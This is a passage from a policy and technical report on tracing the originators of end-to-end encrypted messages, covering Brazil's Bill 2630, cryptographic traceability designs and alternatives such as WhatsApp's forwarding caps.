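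Only a judge could order access to the records. The text mentioned liability for mass forwarding of unlawful content and evidence in criminal cases, but EFF found it unclear whether access required both. If it did, police could use the records only in criminal investigations of mass forwarding. If either was enough, the records could also be used in civil lawsuits over forwarded messages, or in criminal cases unrelated to forwarding.

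Article 10 had clearer limits than India's rule. It required a judge's order, set a minimum audience and set a deadline for deleting the records. But India's rule requires only the first sender's name, while Brazil's would have listed everyone who helped a message spread through groups. Brazil's records might also have missed the person who started the message. ITS Rio points out that if someone receives a message privately and then posts it to a group, the records will show that person as its author.

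### How many records to find a few messages

When someone sends a message, the service cannot know whether it will reach 1,000 people, so it has to log every message that might and delete most of the records later. Services do not publish the figures needed to work out how many records this involves, so the calculation here rests on assumptions.

If 100 million people in Brazil each forward two messages a day to groups, the service creates 200 million records a day. It has to hold each record for 15 days, so it stores 3 billion at any time. If 10,000 new messages a day eventually pass both thresholds, and users send each of them to groups 100 times on average, these messages produce 10,000 × 100 × 15 = 15 million records over 15 days. The other 2.985 billion, or 199 out of every 200, concern messages that Article 10 was not meant to cover.

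The number could be higher, because the definition in Article 10 depended on people sending the same message, whether or not they used the forward button. EFF assumes that services would log all forwarded messages. ITS Rio concludes that they would have to monitor every message sent to a group, since they could identify matching messages only by comparing all of them. The table adds this case, assuming that each user sends ten messages a day to groups.

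| | Log forwarded messages only | Log every message to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100 million |
| Logged messages per user per day | 2 | 10 |
| Records held during the 15-day window | 3 billion | 15 billion |
| Records of messages that pass the thresholds | 15 million | 15 million |
| Share of records that Article 10 was meant to cover | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Raising the audience threshold from 1,000 people to 100,000 would not have solved this. The service would keep fewer records for three months, but it would still need all 3 billion to find out which messages qualified. Shortening the window to one day would reduce the number of records held to 200 million, but the service would miss any message that spread slowly. Even a 15-day window could lose the person who started a rumour if the rumour passed between a few groups for three weeks before it became popular.

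The records would have been inexpensive to store. At 100 bytes each, 3 billion records take up 300 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. That small size would also have made it easier to steal a list of what 100 million people had forwarded. Cryptographers have proposed designs that would let the service store or see less, but the bill did not require any particular design.

### The sponsors' case

Aguiar and colleagues report that supporters argued the police could not investigate organised disinformation without the records. Supporters also objected that WhatsApp lets a message reach as many people as a television programme while giving its distributors the secrecy of a private conversation. In their view, a service should be either private and suited to small groups or public and open to scrutiny. EFF replies that even with a tracing rule, people could pass messages on without preserving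 their origin. That is a good reason to doubt the rule would work, but it does not answer the argument that people who address a mass audience should be accountable for what they send.

The sponsors' best evidence came from the 2018 election. In October 2021 the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them, dismissed cases that sought to remove Bolsonaro over bulk messaging. The judges accepted that bulk sending had taken place, but found too little proof of what the messages contained, how many people they had reached and what effect they had had. If investigators had obtained a copy of a message within three months, the records required by Article 10 would have shown how many people received it, but not who paid for it.

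### What the critics objected to

The critics' most practical objection was that the rule would catch the wrong people. ITS Rio gives the example of "bom dia" (good morning) and "b0m d14", which mean the same to a reader but produce different computer codes. A firm that sends messages in bulk could vary each copy in this way, while ordinary users, who have no reason to disguise a message, would leave a complete trail. Aguiar and colleagues therefore expected the rule to burden journalists, activists and the general public, while professional bulk senders escaped it.

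Article 11 of the Senate bill also banned third-party software made for mass forwarding. But firms that already used such software in violation of WhatsApp's terms had little reason to respect a tracing system.

EFF adds that the rule would wrongly put the burden of proof on users. Someone who forwarded a viral message might have to show that they meant no harm, and someone who was the first to post it on the service but did not write it might have to prove that they were not the author.

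People also disagreed about whether the records would reveal what users had written. Article 10 was supposed to protect the content of messages, but its records would have had the same weakness as the hashes that India's ministry suggested. ITS Rio warns that anyone with the database and a copy of a message could find every phone that had shared it. An employer, for example, could look for the workers who had passed on a leaked memo. EFF notes that a message's full history may also reveal the members of a community, such as people who share a belief or speak a minority language, even though they have broken no law.

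ITS Rio also makes a weaker claim, that a central database could help attackers work out the encryption process itself. But the Signal Protocol, the main encryption method that messaging apps use, is already public, and its security depends on secret keys. The privacy objection is strong enough without this claim, because the database would expose who had sent a known message even if nobody broke the encryption.

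Aguiar and colleagues object most strongly to collecting data about people who are not under suspicion. They compare Article 10 to a 2006 European Union directive that required telecommunications companies to keep records of everyone's communications. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014, partly because it covered the whole population and did not limit use of the records to serious crime.

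The Marco Civil already makes internet services keep some records about all their users, which the sponsors could cite as a precedent. Those records show when an account connected and from which internet address, whereas Article 10 would have added what a person had shared and with how large an audience. Aguiar and colleagues recall that the Marco Civil's drafters, after long debate, deliberately kept the list of compulsory records short because each addition treats more of people's ordinary behaviour as potential evidence.

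Both groups suggested investigating the business of bulk messaging instead. ITS Rio proposed tracing payments from a campaign to the people who ordered it, and Aguiar and colleagues proposed pursuing the firms that trade in illegally obtained phone numbers. These firms have bank accounts, suppliers and customers, so investigators can investigate them without records about everyone else. The method works less well against people who spread false stories without payment.

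### Recording a suspect's contacts instead

After a series of public hearings, Orlando Silva, the member of the lower house in charge of the bill, published a new version in late October 2021 that no longer contained the tracing rule. It also dropped a general scheme for identifying users and a requirement that companies give their staff in Brazil remote access to user databases. EFF, which had opposed all three, sees the changes as a response to criticism from civil society.

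The outcome was in doubt until the end. A few days before Silva's report, an informal draft circulated that would have required services to be able to identify the original sender of any widely spread message. The draft resembled India's rule. EFF considered it worse than the Senate's version because it did not define a mass message or limit how long services could keep the data.

Silva's official text replaced tracing with a metadata preservation order. Under Article 13, a court could order a messaging service to begin recording the times at which a named user sent and received messages and audio calls, and to hand over the records. An order could last up to 15 days, and a judge could renew it for a total of up to 60 days. Orders had to meet the conditions of Brazil's 1996 law on telephone tapping. The article did not allow general requests, orders that went beyond a service's technical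 limits, or any link between the records and the content of messages.

Targeted court orders would have intruded much less on privacy. If judges approved orders for 1,000 suspects, each of whom sent and received a total of 100 messages a day, 60 days would produce 6 million records, compared with 3 billion in the earlier calculation. Aguiar and colleagues compared four proposals and rated the Senate's text as a very high interference with basic rights. They rated interference lowest for a plan by a commission of jurists, which, like Silva's article, relied on court orders about particular people. They rated it medium for a similar plan that let officials request preservation without a judge.

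The two kinds of record are also useful for different investigations. Records kept under a preservation order, like those WhatsApp already supplies to police elsewhere, cannot show who started a rumour last week. They are more useful against a firm that keeps sending messages, because its accounts would show bursts of activity at regular times. EFF noted that no Brazilian law directly authorised judges to demand such records.

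Silva's version also created a separate privacy risk by requiring platforms to publish the national identity number of anyone who paid for content mentioning a party or candidate. This would have helped people see who funded such content, but EFF feared that it would expose individuals to harassment and let others build lists of citizens by their political views.

### A postponed vote

The lower house did not vote on the bill in 2021 or 2022. Interest revived after Bolsonaro's supporters attacked the buildings of Congress, the Supreme Federal Court and the presidency on 8 January 2023, and the house scheduled a vote for 2 May. By then the main disputes were over the duties of social media companies and payments to news publishers.

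Technology companies campaigned against the bill. Google placed a link on its search page warning that the bill could make the internet worse, and removed it after the government's consumer protection agency intervened. On 9 May Telegram told its Brazilian users that the bill would end free speech. Moraes ordered Telegram to delete the message and threatened to suspend the app. Telegram complied. By then the house had postponed the vote at Silva's request, amid doubts that the bill would pass.

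The campaign may have helped stop the bill in 2023, but it does not explain why Silva removed the tracing rule 18 months earlier. In April 2024 the speaker of the lower house, Arthur Lira, set the bill aside and announced a working group to start again. The bill remains pending.

That month Justice Dias Toffoli announced that the Supreme Federal Court would go ahead with a case on platform liability because Congress had not acted, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF mira as big techs* (2024).

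### Liability for platforms, with an exception for private messages

The case concerned Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which made a platform liable for a user's post only if it had ignored a specific court order to remove it. Folha do Progresso's *Com maioria, STF retoma quarta-feira julgamento sobre redes sociais* reported that before the court resumed the case in June 2025, seven justices had already voted for wider liability and only André Mendonça had voted against. The court ruled that month that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, and on 17 June 2026 it settled the final wording, according to the local news site Itabira Online.

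Toffoli's consolidated text, *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, gives the details and records where colleagues were outvoted, though the published judgment may be worded differently in places. A platform must now generally pay for harm caused by criminal or otherwise unlawful posts if it leaves them up after someone notifies it, unless it has examined the complaint and reasonably doubts that the content is unlawful.

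A messaging service such as WhatsApp is still liable for what a user writes in a private chat only if it disobeys a court order. This rule now applies only to communications between individuals, which the constitution protects as secret. The same exception covers email and closed video or voice meetings.

The rules are stricter for unlawful content spread through paid advertising or artificial means, such as networks of automated accounts. In these cases, the court presumes that the platform is at fault, even if nobody has complained. The platform can avoid liability by showing that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the content unavailable.

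This shifts the burden from the people who forward a message to the company whose service was used to spread it artificially, and it requires no log of what ordinary users share. A company can also look for automated sending without reading messages, because an account that writes to thousands of strangers within minutes stands out in the metadata.

Toffoli's text does not specify how the two rules fit together on an encrypted service. When software sends the same false story to 100,000 people in separate chats, each message looks like a private communication, but the distribution is artificial. If the exception for private messages applies, WhatsApp needs to act only on a court order. If the presumption of fault applies, WhatsApp would have to show that it tried to stop the sending, although it cannot read the story or withdraw the copies already delivered. The answer matters because campaigns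 like this led to Bill 2630.

The ruling also requires internet companies operating in Brazil to keep a representative there with full powers to answer to the courts and pay fines. X had refused to appoint one in 2024. The justices asked Congress to pass a new law and left the government free to regulate in the meantime. In June 2026 a political party, the PRD, challenged a decree that changes the Marco Civil's regulations, according to Justiça em Foco's *PRD questiona no STF decreto que altera regulamentação do Marco Civil* (2026).

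The court is also considering access to metadata, in a case on whether the authorities may obtain internet address data without a judge's order. The justices suspended the case in August 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF suspende julgamento sobre acesso a dados de IP sem ordem judicial* (2026). Justice Cristiano Zanin voted to require an order except in extremely urgent cases involving a risk to life.

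### Rules for candidates

Toffoli's text leaves in force Brazil's election laws and the Superior Electoral Court's rules, which forbid campaigns from sending bulk messages to people who have not agreed to receive them. In February 2024 the court added rules that require campaigns to label content made with AI and forbid them from using deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of a person) to help or harm a candidate. Candidates who break the deepfake ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their office.

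Such rules are easier to enforce than a duty to trace messages, because the electoral court knows who the candidates are and they have an office to lose. But it is hard to prove that a campaign was responsible for an anonymous message. In October 2021, on the same day it dismissed the bulk-messaging cases against Bolsonaro, the court removed Fernando Francischini, a state legislator from Paraná. He had falsely claimed during the 2018 election that voting machines were rigged. He made the claim in a live broadcast on his own Facebook page, so the court already had a recording and knew who was speaking.

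## Technical designs for tracing encrypted messages

Neither India's rule nor Brazil's bill specified how a service should trace a message it cannot read. Computer scientists have proposed several methods, most of which would keep ordinary messages secret but let the service find out who sent a particular one. In *Thinking about traceability* (Cryptography Engineering, 2021), the cryptographer Matthew Green separates the secrecy of a message's content from the secrecy of who sent it. When millions of people have seen a picture, hiding it from the service no longer matters much, but the people who passed it on may still need protection, for example if it mocks a ruler.

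To compare the designs, suppose Ana alters a photograph on her computer and sends it to Bruno through an encrypted app. Bruno uses the forward button to send it to Carla. Carla takes a screenshot and sends it to Davi. Either Carla or Davi then reports the picture, and the service tries to find out where it came from.

### A tag that names the first sender

In 2019, V. Kamakoti was a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and a member of the board that advises the prime minister's office on national security. In a lecture that July, he said that if WhatsApp considered it technically impossible to show a message's originator, "I can show that it is possible", according to Eastern Mirror's *WhatsApp messages can be traced without diluting encryption* (2019). Two weeks later, the Madras High Court asked him for a report. He submitted it on 31 July with two options, as Communications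 Today reported.

In the open option, Ana's phone would attach her phone number to the picture, and the number would stay attached each time someone forwarded it. Every recipient would therefore learn who sent it first, as Inc42's *Madras High Court Reviews Suggestions For Tracing WhatsApp Messages* points out. Carla would get Ana's number even if they had never met. In the encrypted option, Ana's phone would lock the number with WhatsApp's public key, and only WhatsApp's private key could unlock it, according to the Internet Society (2020). IT for Change's *WhatsApp Challenges Govt* adds that WhatsApp would use the private key only after a court order.

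This design adds the least overhead. The tag travels with the picture, so the service stores no record of messages, and the phone has to encrypt only one number for each new message. A report reveals only the first sender. But a single private key would decrypt the tags on everyone's messages, so anyone who stole it could identify the first sender of any message they had a copy of.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, opposed the proposal in an affidavit that August, according to LiveLaw's *Whatsapp Traceability* (2019). It also filed a submission by Manoj Prabhakaran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, who argued that the tracing was open to falsification and would not work in the long term, as Legal Era reports. The tag can be falsified because the sender's own phone writes it. EFF had the same concern about unofficial apps in Brazil.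 Encrypting the tag doesn't solve this, because the encryption key is public and a modified app could use it to encrypt somebody else's number.

A digital signature that only Ana's phone could produce would stop other people from using her number. But Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh object in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* that signatures would make it harder for users to deny having sent a message and might reveal the first sender before anyone had reported anything.

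### A searchable store of hashes

India's IT ministry suggested comparing hashes. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the proposal as a database of hashes of everything users send. Ana's phone would compute the picture's hash before encrypting it and send the hash to the service, which would store it with her account and the time. The service would search these records for the earliest match to the hash of the police's copy.

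The simplest form of this design has no secret key, so anyone who can read the database can search it for a file and find everyone who sent an identical copy, including Bruno. A standard hash is 32 bytes long. Peale and colleagues put WhatsApp's traffic at about 100 billion messages a day, so the hashes alone would fill 3.2 terabytes a day, not counting the accounts and times stored with them.

The larger problem is that people can guess short messages. EFF explains that WhatsApp's encryption scrambles the same text differently each time, so an outsider cannot confirm a guess. But with a hash database, the service could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one Ana had sent. ITS Rio notes that, for this reason, the strongest encryption protocols do not attach any identifier derived from a message's content.

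The earliest match may also be unrelated to the message under investigation. Thousands of people type "bom dia" every morning without copying it from one another. Article 19 (2022), a free-expression organisation, describes a case in which two users start separate chains with the same content and only the later chain goes viral, which makes it unclear which user is the first originator. If a stranger had found Ana's picture on a website and sent it on the app an hour before she did, the search would identify the stranger.

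In *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (nadim.computer, 2021), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi proposed a version that would not expose messages to guessing. It uses message franking, which Facebook Messenger adopted in 2016 to check complaints. The sender's phone puts a random number inside the encrypted message and computes a code from that number and the text. Facebook then uses its own key to bind the code to the sender, the recipient and the time. A recipient who complains reveals the text and the random number, which lets Facebook confirm who sent the message. Kobeissi suggested that Facebook could find an originator by checking the codes for a known text and sorting them by date.

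But each message gets a different random number, so the codes for Ana's message and Bruno's forward do not match, even though the picture is the same. Facebook could check Ana's code only with the random number stored on Bruno's phone, and if Bruno hands that over, he can also say who sent him the picture. Kobeissi had a stronger case when he disputed WhatsApp's statement that experts had found tracing to break encryption. He noted that every source WhatsApp cited was a legal or social non-profit. One was the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose *Outside Looking In* takes the view that franking preserves the protection users expect from encryption and that tracing does not.

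### Traceback after a report

*Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) describes a system in which the service stores encrypted data about every message but can read it only after a recipient reports a message. The stored records form a chain, and each contains the key to the one before.

When Ana sends the picture, her phone and Bruno's share a new random key, k₁. Her phone sends the service a label computed from k₁ and the picture, along with an encrypted pointer that refers to no earlier message, because she is starting the chain. When Bruno forwards the picture, his phone and Carla's share another key, k₂. The service receives a label computed from k₂ and the picture, along with a pointer containing k₁, encrypted with k₂.

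If Carla reports the picture, her phone sends the picture and k₂ to the service. The service recomputes the label, finds the record of Bruno's message and unlocks k₁. It then uses k₁ to find the record of Ana's message in the same way. Ana's pointer leads to no other record, so the service concludes that she started the chain.

The service stores only encrypted records, and users' phones hold the keys. When someone reports a message, the service can decrypt only the records on the path from the original sender to that person. In a second version of the design, the service can also trace the message forwards and find everyone who received it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation under encryption, illustrates the difference with five people. A sends a message to B and C, B forwards it to D, and C forwards it to E, who reports it. The first version reveals A and C, and the second also reveals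 B and D, who had no contact with E.

Both versions need little computing. Tyagi and colleagues measured less than 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) on the phone and less than 100 microseconds for each step of a trace. The main burden is storage, because the service has to keep a record of every message. Tyagi and colleagues estimated about 2 terabytes a month for a service carrying a billion messages a day. Peale and colleagues calculated that the path version would need 36 bytes a message, or 3.6 terabytes a day at WhatsApp's volume.

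A single report is enough to start a trace. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a government agent who receives a leaked document and exposes the leaker with one complaint. Tyagi and colleagues raised the possibility of such abuse and suggested remedies for future work to explore, such as requiring several reports or letting moderators judge the content first. Green objected to postponing these protections, arguing that building access for the police is relatively easy and that preventing its misuse is the unsolved scientific problem. He also objected that a tool justified by the need to find a message's originator would identify everyone who had forwarded it along the way.

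### Source tracking

Peale and colleagues designed a system that identifies the first sender without revealing anyone who forwarded the message. When Ana sends the picture, her phone gives the service a commitment, a code that matches only that picture but does not reveal it. The service encrypts Ana's identity with a key that only it holds, signs it together with the commitment, and sends the signed packet to Bruno's phone. When Bruno forwards the picture, the packet travels inside the encrypted message. His phone also sends the service a commitment to an empty message, so the service cannot tell that he is forwarding something.

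If Carla reports the picture, her phone sends it with the packet. The service checks its own signature and decrypts Ana's identity, but learns nothing about Bruno. Peale and colleagues think this matters most in cases such as a journalist reporting a false story. Traceback would reveal who passed the story to the journalist, while source tracking would reveal only the first sender.

The service stores nothing about individual messages, because the packets stay on users' phones. In the faster of two versions, sending a message takes 201 microseconds instead of 175, and the service does 20 microseconds of extra work. The faster version lets someone who receives the same picture twice tell whether both copies came from the same first sender. The slower version hides this, but the service needs 4.1 milliseconds per message. At 100 billion messages a day, the faster version would keep about 23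 processor cores busy around the clock, and the slower one about 4,700.

### Waiting for hundreds of complaints

Liu and colleagues designed FACTS, which also identifies only the first sender, but not until many people have complained about a message. They reason that false stories reach many people and draw many complaints, while a leak usually reaches few. The hard part is counting complaints without letting the service see which message they concern.

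The service keeps one table of 96 million bits, all initially zero, which takes up 12 megabytes. Each message and each user has a random set of positions in the table. With a threshold of 1,000 complaints, a message has about 7,400 positions and a user about 47,000. To complain about the picture, Carla's phone looks for a position that is in both her set and the picture's and still contains a zero, and asks the service to change it to a one. The two sets share about 3.6 positions on average (47,000 × 7,400 ÷ 96 million), so they have at least one in common about 97 per cent of the time. If no such position is available, the phone changes another of Carla's positions. The service can see that Carla has complained, but not which message she complained about.

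Carla's phone has the picture, so it can find the picture's positions and count the ones there. Complaints about other messages put some of those ones there by chance. FACTS therefore calculates how many ones to expect after 1,000 complaints about the picture. When the count reaches that number, the phone sends the picture to the service with a tag containing Ana's encrypted identity, and the service decrypts her identity.

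In tests with up to a million complaints, the number needed to trigger a disclosure was on average within about 10 of the threshold, even when the threshold was 1,000. The method works best with thresholds in the hundreds or higher. It adds just under 100 milliseconds to each message, of which 80 milliseconds are simulated network delay. The service has to handle complaints one at a time. With a delay of 200 milliseconds for each, it could process only 432,000 a day, so Liu and colleagues suggest separate servers for different regions.

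A large enough group can still misuse the system by complaining together about an honest message, so the designers recommend that a person review the message before the service acts. A high threshold also works poorly for some crimes. People who willingly exchange child abuse images do not complain about them, and a rumour could provoke an attack in one village before hundreds of people had reported it.

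### Why the named sender may not be the author

The table shows whom the service would identify in the example and how much data it would store. The entries for the hash design are based on the app forwarding an identical file.

| Design | If Carla reports the forwarded picture | If Davi reports the screenshot | Storage by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted tag | Ana | Carla | No message records |
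| Hash store | Ana and Bruno, and anyone else who sent the same file | Carla | At least 32 bytes a message |
| Path traceback | Ana and Bruno | Carla | 36 bytes a message |
| Source tracking | Ana | Carla | No message records |
| FACTS | Ana, after hundreds of complaints | Carla, after hundreds of complaints about the screenshot | One 12-megabyte table |

The app treats Carla's screenshot as a new message because it is a new file, even though she did not make the picture. Ana made the picture, but the service would also name her if she had saved it from a website or received it on Telegram. Peale and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system.

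### How people could avoid or mislead a trace

Changing one pixel gives a picture a new hash. Perceptual hashes are similar for similar-looking pictures, so they could connect Carla's screenshot to Ana's picture. But a phone would have to compute a perceptual hash of every picture before encryption and share that hash with the service, which moves towards client-side scanning, the checking of content on the user's device. The other designs do not compare content, so anyone who edits a picture outside the app and sends it again starts a new chain.

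The same happens when someone retypes or copies and pastes a message. *Impact Tracing* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inherent limitation of every existing tracing scheme for encrypted messaging. Moving a picture from one app to another has the same effect, since neither company has the other's records.

The cryptographic designs handle modified apps much better than Kamakoti's tag. In traceback and source tracking, the recipient's phone checks the tracing data, and an official app rejects any message whose data is missing or invalid. Ana therefore cannot send Bruno an untraceable picture if he uses the official app, and she cannot put another user's name on it. If both use modified apps, she can send him the picture without leaving a usable record, and the trace will end at Bruno. Tyagi and colleagues accept that a malicious user can break the chain this way, but point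 out that this user is then blamed as the source.

Green finds the additional cryptography hard to justify. He argues that if everyone uses the official app, Kamakoti's simple tag is enough and exposes fewer people. He guesses the designers would answer that the originator may cheat, but most people who forward the message will not. That answer is reasonable, because a forger has more reason to modify the app than the people who forward the forgery.

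Users can't frame each other in these designs, but the company could frame any of them. In source tracking and FACTS, the service signs the record of who first sent a message, so a dishonest service could sign a false one. Peale and colleagues also ensure that only the service can verify a report, so a leaked report proves nothing against the person it names. But a court would then have to take the company's word for who sent the message.

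### What a partial trace is worth to investigators

Defenders of tracing can reply that police do not need a perfect trace. If the service names Carla, officers can ask her who sent her the picture, and she can point them to Bruno. A trace also works when people in the chain have deleted the message or refuse to help. And many people will use the forward button because it is convenient, which leaves long stretches of a chain intact.

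How much this helps depends on where the chain breaks. In the example, a trace from Davi's copy gives them nothing, because Davi already knows that Carla sent it to him. Someone who plans to spread a forgery can also deliberately break the chain at the start, where the police most need it, by posting the picture on a website and letting strangers bring it into the app. The trace will then lead to one of those strangers, who may be a useful witness but whom officials may mistake for the culprit. India's rule encourages this mistake by calling that person the "first originator".

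### Designs since 2022

Newer work has focused on limiting whom a trace exposes and how much users must trust the company. *Anonymous Traceback for End-to-End Encryption* (Kenney, Tang and Wu, 2022) adapted traceback to messaging systems that preserve users' anonymity, whereas earlier designs such as source tracking need the service to know who is writing to whom.

Wang and colleagues designed a system to find the people who did most to spread a message, because forwarding usually contributes more than authorship to the spread of misinformation. A second server, which an independent organisation could run, stores the tracing labels. When the messaging company checks whether a label exists, this server sometimes returns a false positive. The false positives hide people who only received the message or forwarded it once, but the main spreaders still stand out statistically. In simulations on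 real social-network data, the results agreed 82 to 99 per cent with those from the true forwarding records, depending on the amount of false data. The system stores 6 bytes a message, a sixth of what path traceback needs, but its privacy protection fails if the operators of the two servers secretly cooperate.

Green, who had criticised the earlier designs, co-wrote the most recent proposal, *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025). It describes signatures that reveal a message's originator only after a long chain of forwards and keep everyone else anonymous. This protection holds even if the company's server is malicious. The paper also proves that the signature cannot stay short if the originator is fully anonymous after a given number of forwards and traceable after just one more. If the rules leave a wider gap between the two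 numbers, the signature need not grow as the chain gets longer.

This removes much of the need to trust the company, a weakness of source tracking and FACTS. But a leaked document can also go viral, and the length of its forwarding chain does not show whether its first sender committed a crime.

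## Measures used instead of tracing messages

While the Delhi High Court left India's tracing rule undecided and Brazil's lower house dropped its own, WhatsApp and the Indian government tried measures that do not require knowing who started a message. Some change the service for every user. These include caps on forwarding, a check on the SIM card in the phone and a block on Telegram throughout India that lasted about a week in June 2026. Others, such as closing a bulk sender's account, affect only accounts or messages that somebody has picked out.

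### Caps on forwarding

In July 2018, after the killings in India, WhatsApp introduced the first caps on forwarding in a test that let users forward a message to no more than 20 chats at once. In India it set the limit at five and removed the quick forward button next to photos and videos, as Fortune (2018) reported. In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to everyone, according to an update to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

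When the caps began, a group could have up to 256 members. The table shows how many other people a single forward could reach if every chat was a full group.

| Limit | Chats per forward | Other people reached, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 256 | 65,280 |
| July 2018, outside India | 20 | 5,100 |
| July 2018 in India, January 2019 elsewhere | 5 | 1,275 |
| April 2020, for messages already forwarded many times | 1 | 255 |

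The phone enforces the caps using the forwarding mark inside the encrypted message. After five forwards, the app treats a message as frequently forwarded, according to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*. The recipient then sees a double arrow, indicating that the message did not originate with a close contact. WhatsApp does not need a log of who sent what, so the caps barely reduce privacy, but they slow a flood warning as much as a false rumour.

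WhatsApp said its earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25 per cent. Within two weeks of introducing the one-chat limit, it reported a 70 per cent fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures come from the company and count true and false messages alike. They also exclude messages that people copied and sent as new ones to get around the limit.

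Copying seems to be common. *Don't Break the Chain*, a study of about 10 million messages in 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found that users could easily get around the limits. For media that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" in at least one of the groups, it found that 59 per cent of the duplicates lacked the label. Not all of these are evasion, since the same video can reach one group after two forwards and another after ten. But a recipient who relies on the label to spot viral content will miss more than half of the copies.

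### Whether caps stop a rumour or slow it

The five-chat cap stops a rumour from spreading only if hardly anyone wants to share it. A rumour grows as long as each person who forwards it leads, on average, to more than one other person forwarding it. A message forwarded to five full groups with no members in common reaches 1,275 people, so it will grow if more than one in 1,275 of them does the same. With a limit of 20 groups, the threshold would be one in 5,100. Real groups are smaller and overlap, but even with 50 members each, a rumour would grow under the five-chat cap if more than one recipient in 245 forwarded it to five more groups.

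Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested forwarding limits using data from real networks. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around each country's election and collected the images posted there. The data covered 6,470 groups and about 389,000 users. They mapped the routes a message could take by linking any two groups that shared a member. In India, 93 per cent of the groups belonged to a single connected network, where a message needed about three steps on average to get from one group to another.

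Melo and colleagues simulated a rumour on this map with a model normally used for epidemics. One randomly chosen user starts the rumour by sending it to some of their groups. Everyone in those groups is "exposed", and each exposed person has some probability of becoming "infected", which means forwarding it too. They repeated the simulation with limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups per person and with different probabilities of sharing.

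Lower forwarding limits slowed the rumour. The paper reports a slowdown of about tenfold in one passage and up to a hundredfold in another, which compares a limit of five chats with the original 256. But highly shareable content still reached the whole network.

How much a delay helps depends on how long people stay interested. In the collected data, 80 per cent of images disappeared within two days, so people may lose interest in a delayed rumour before it reaches most of them. In India, however, the simulation suggested that two days could be enough to reach half the users in public groups. Melo and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp temporarily restrict forwarding by suspected users, especially during elections. WhatsApp would first have to decide whom to suspect, which is hard when it cannot read the messages.

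The simulation covers only public groups, although most WhatsApp conversations are private, and it predates the one-chat limit of 2020. It also cannot show whether slowing rumours reduced attacks. No known study has measured this, even though WhatsApp introduced the caps because of the killings.

### Giving up WhatsApp media before an election

A cap is meant to reduce the number of false stories people see. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing fewer false stories changes what people believe. They recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. Asking people to give up the app completely was impractical, so for three weeks they paid a randomly chosen group to keep automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio turned off and not to open any by hand. Most viral content on WhatsApp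 takes these forms.

A few days after the vote, participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had come across each one before and whether they thought it was true. CSMaP's *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce*, an account by the New York University centre behind the study, reports that people who had avoided media recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false stories than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who had avoided media recalled as few false stories as someone about a third of the way up the comparison group, ranked from fewest to most. Recall of true headlines also fell, but by much less.

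On average, the two groups were equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. But people who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at recognising false rumours, while those who rarely received any became worse. The experiment did not change participants' hostility towards the other side or their well-being.

Exposure can still matter. The survey showed everyone the same headlines, including people who had never received them, so it measured how people judge a story once they see it. Someone who never receives a message about child kidnappers cannot join a mob because of it, even if he would have believed it. The experiment is stronger evidence that caps will not change political opinions than that they cannot prevent panic.

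Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, acknowledge that the Brazilian study covered one country and was too small to detect modest effects reliably. They and others repeated the design before elections in India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, participants either avoided media on WhatsApp or limited their use of the app to a few minutes a day. According to *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, they saw less misinformation and less uncivil discussion, but also kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not change. They reported feeling better, especially those who spent more time offline.

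### Closed accounts and tip lines

WhatsApp can also use metadata to identify bulk senders and close their accounts. This affects far fewer people than a cap, but the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how well this works, because a firm that loses accounts can buy more phone numbers.

Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* reports that before the 2018 election the company contacted 1,400 police officers, prosecutors and judicial authorities in 10 cities about how to request user data. The company also contacted 600 electoral court officials and all 13 presidential campaigns. These figures do not show how many bulk senders the authorities identified with the data.

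Tip lines work despite encryption because recipients can read the messages and choose to pass them on. In the 12 weeks before Brazil's 2018 election, Comprova, a group of news organisations that checked dubious stories, invited the public to send them in by WhatsApp and received about 100,000 messages. Burgos's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* gives as a typical example a genuine photograph of voting machines presented out of context as proof of fraud.

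A tip line shows fact-checkers what is circulating in private chats, which they cannot otherwise see. It exposes only the messages that volunteers choose to share, though some of these may come from friends who did not expect a journalist to read them. The number of tips does not show how many people who received a rumour later saw the correction, which has to spread through the same groups under the same forwarding limits.

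### Tying accounts to a SIM card

In India, the government's concern shifted from rumours to fraud, including "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police officers. *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites government data showing that Indians had reported 22,151 of these scams in 2026 by early December and lost $2.5 billion to cyberfraud of all kinds in 2025. The Supreme Court took up the problem on its own initiative in late 2025. On its orders, the government set up a panel chaired by the home ministry.

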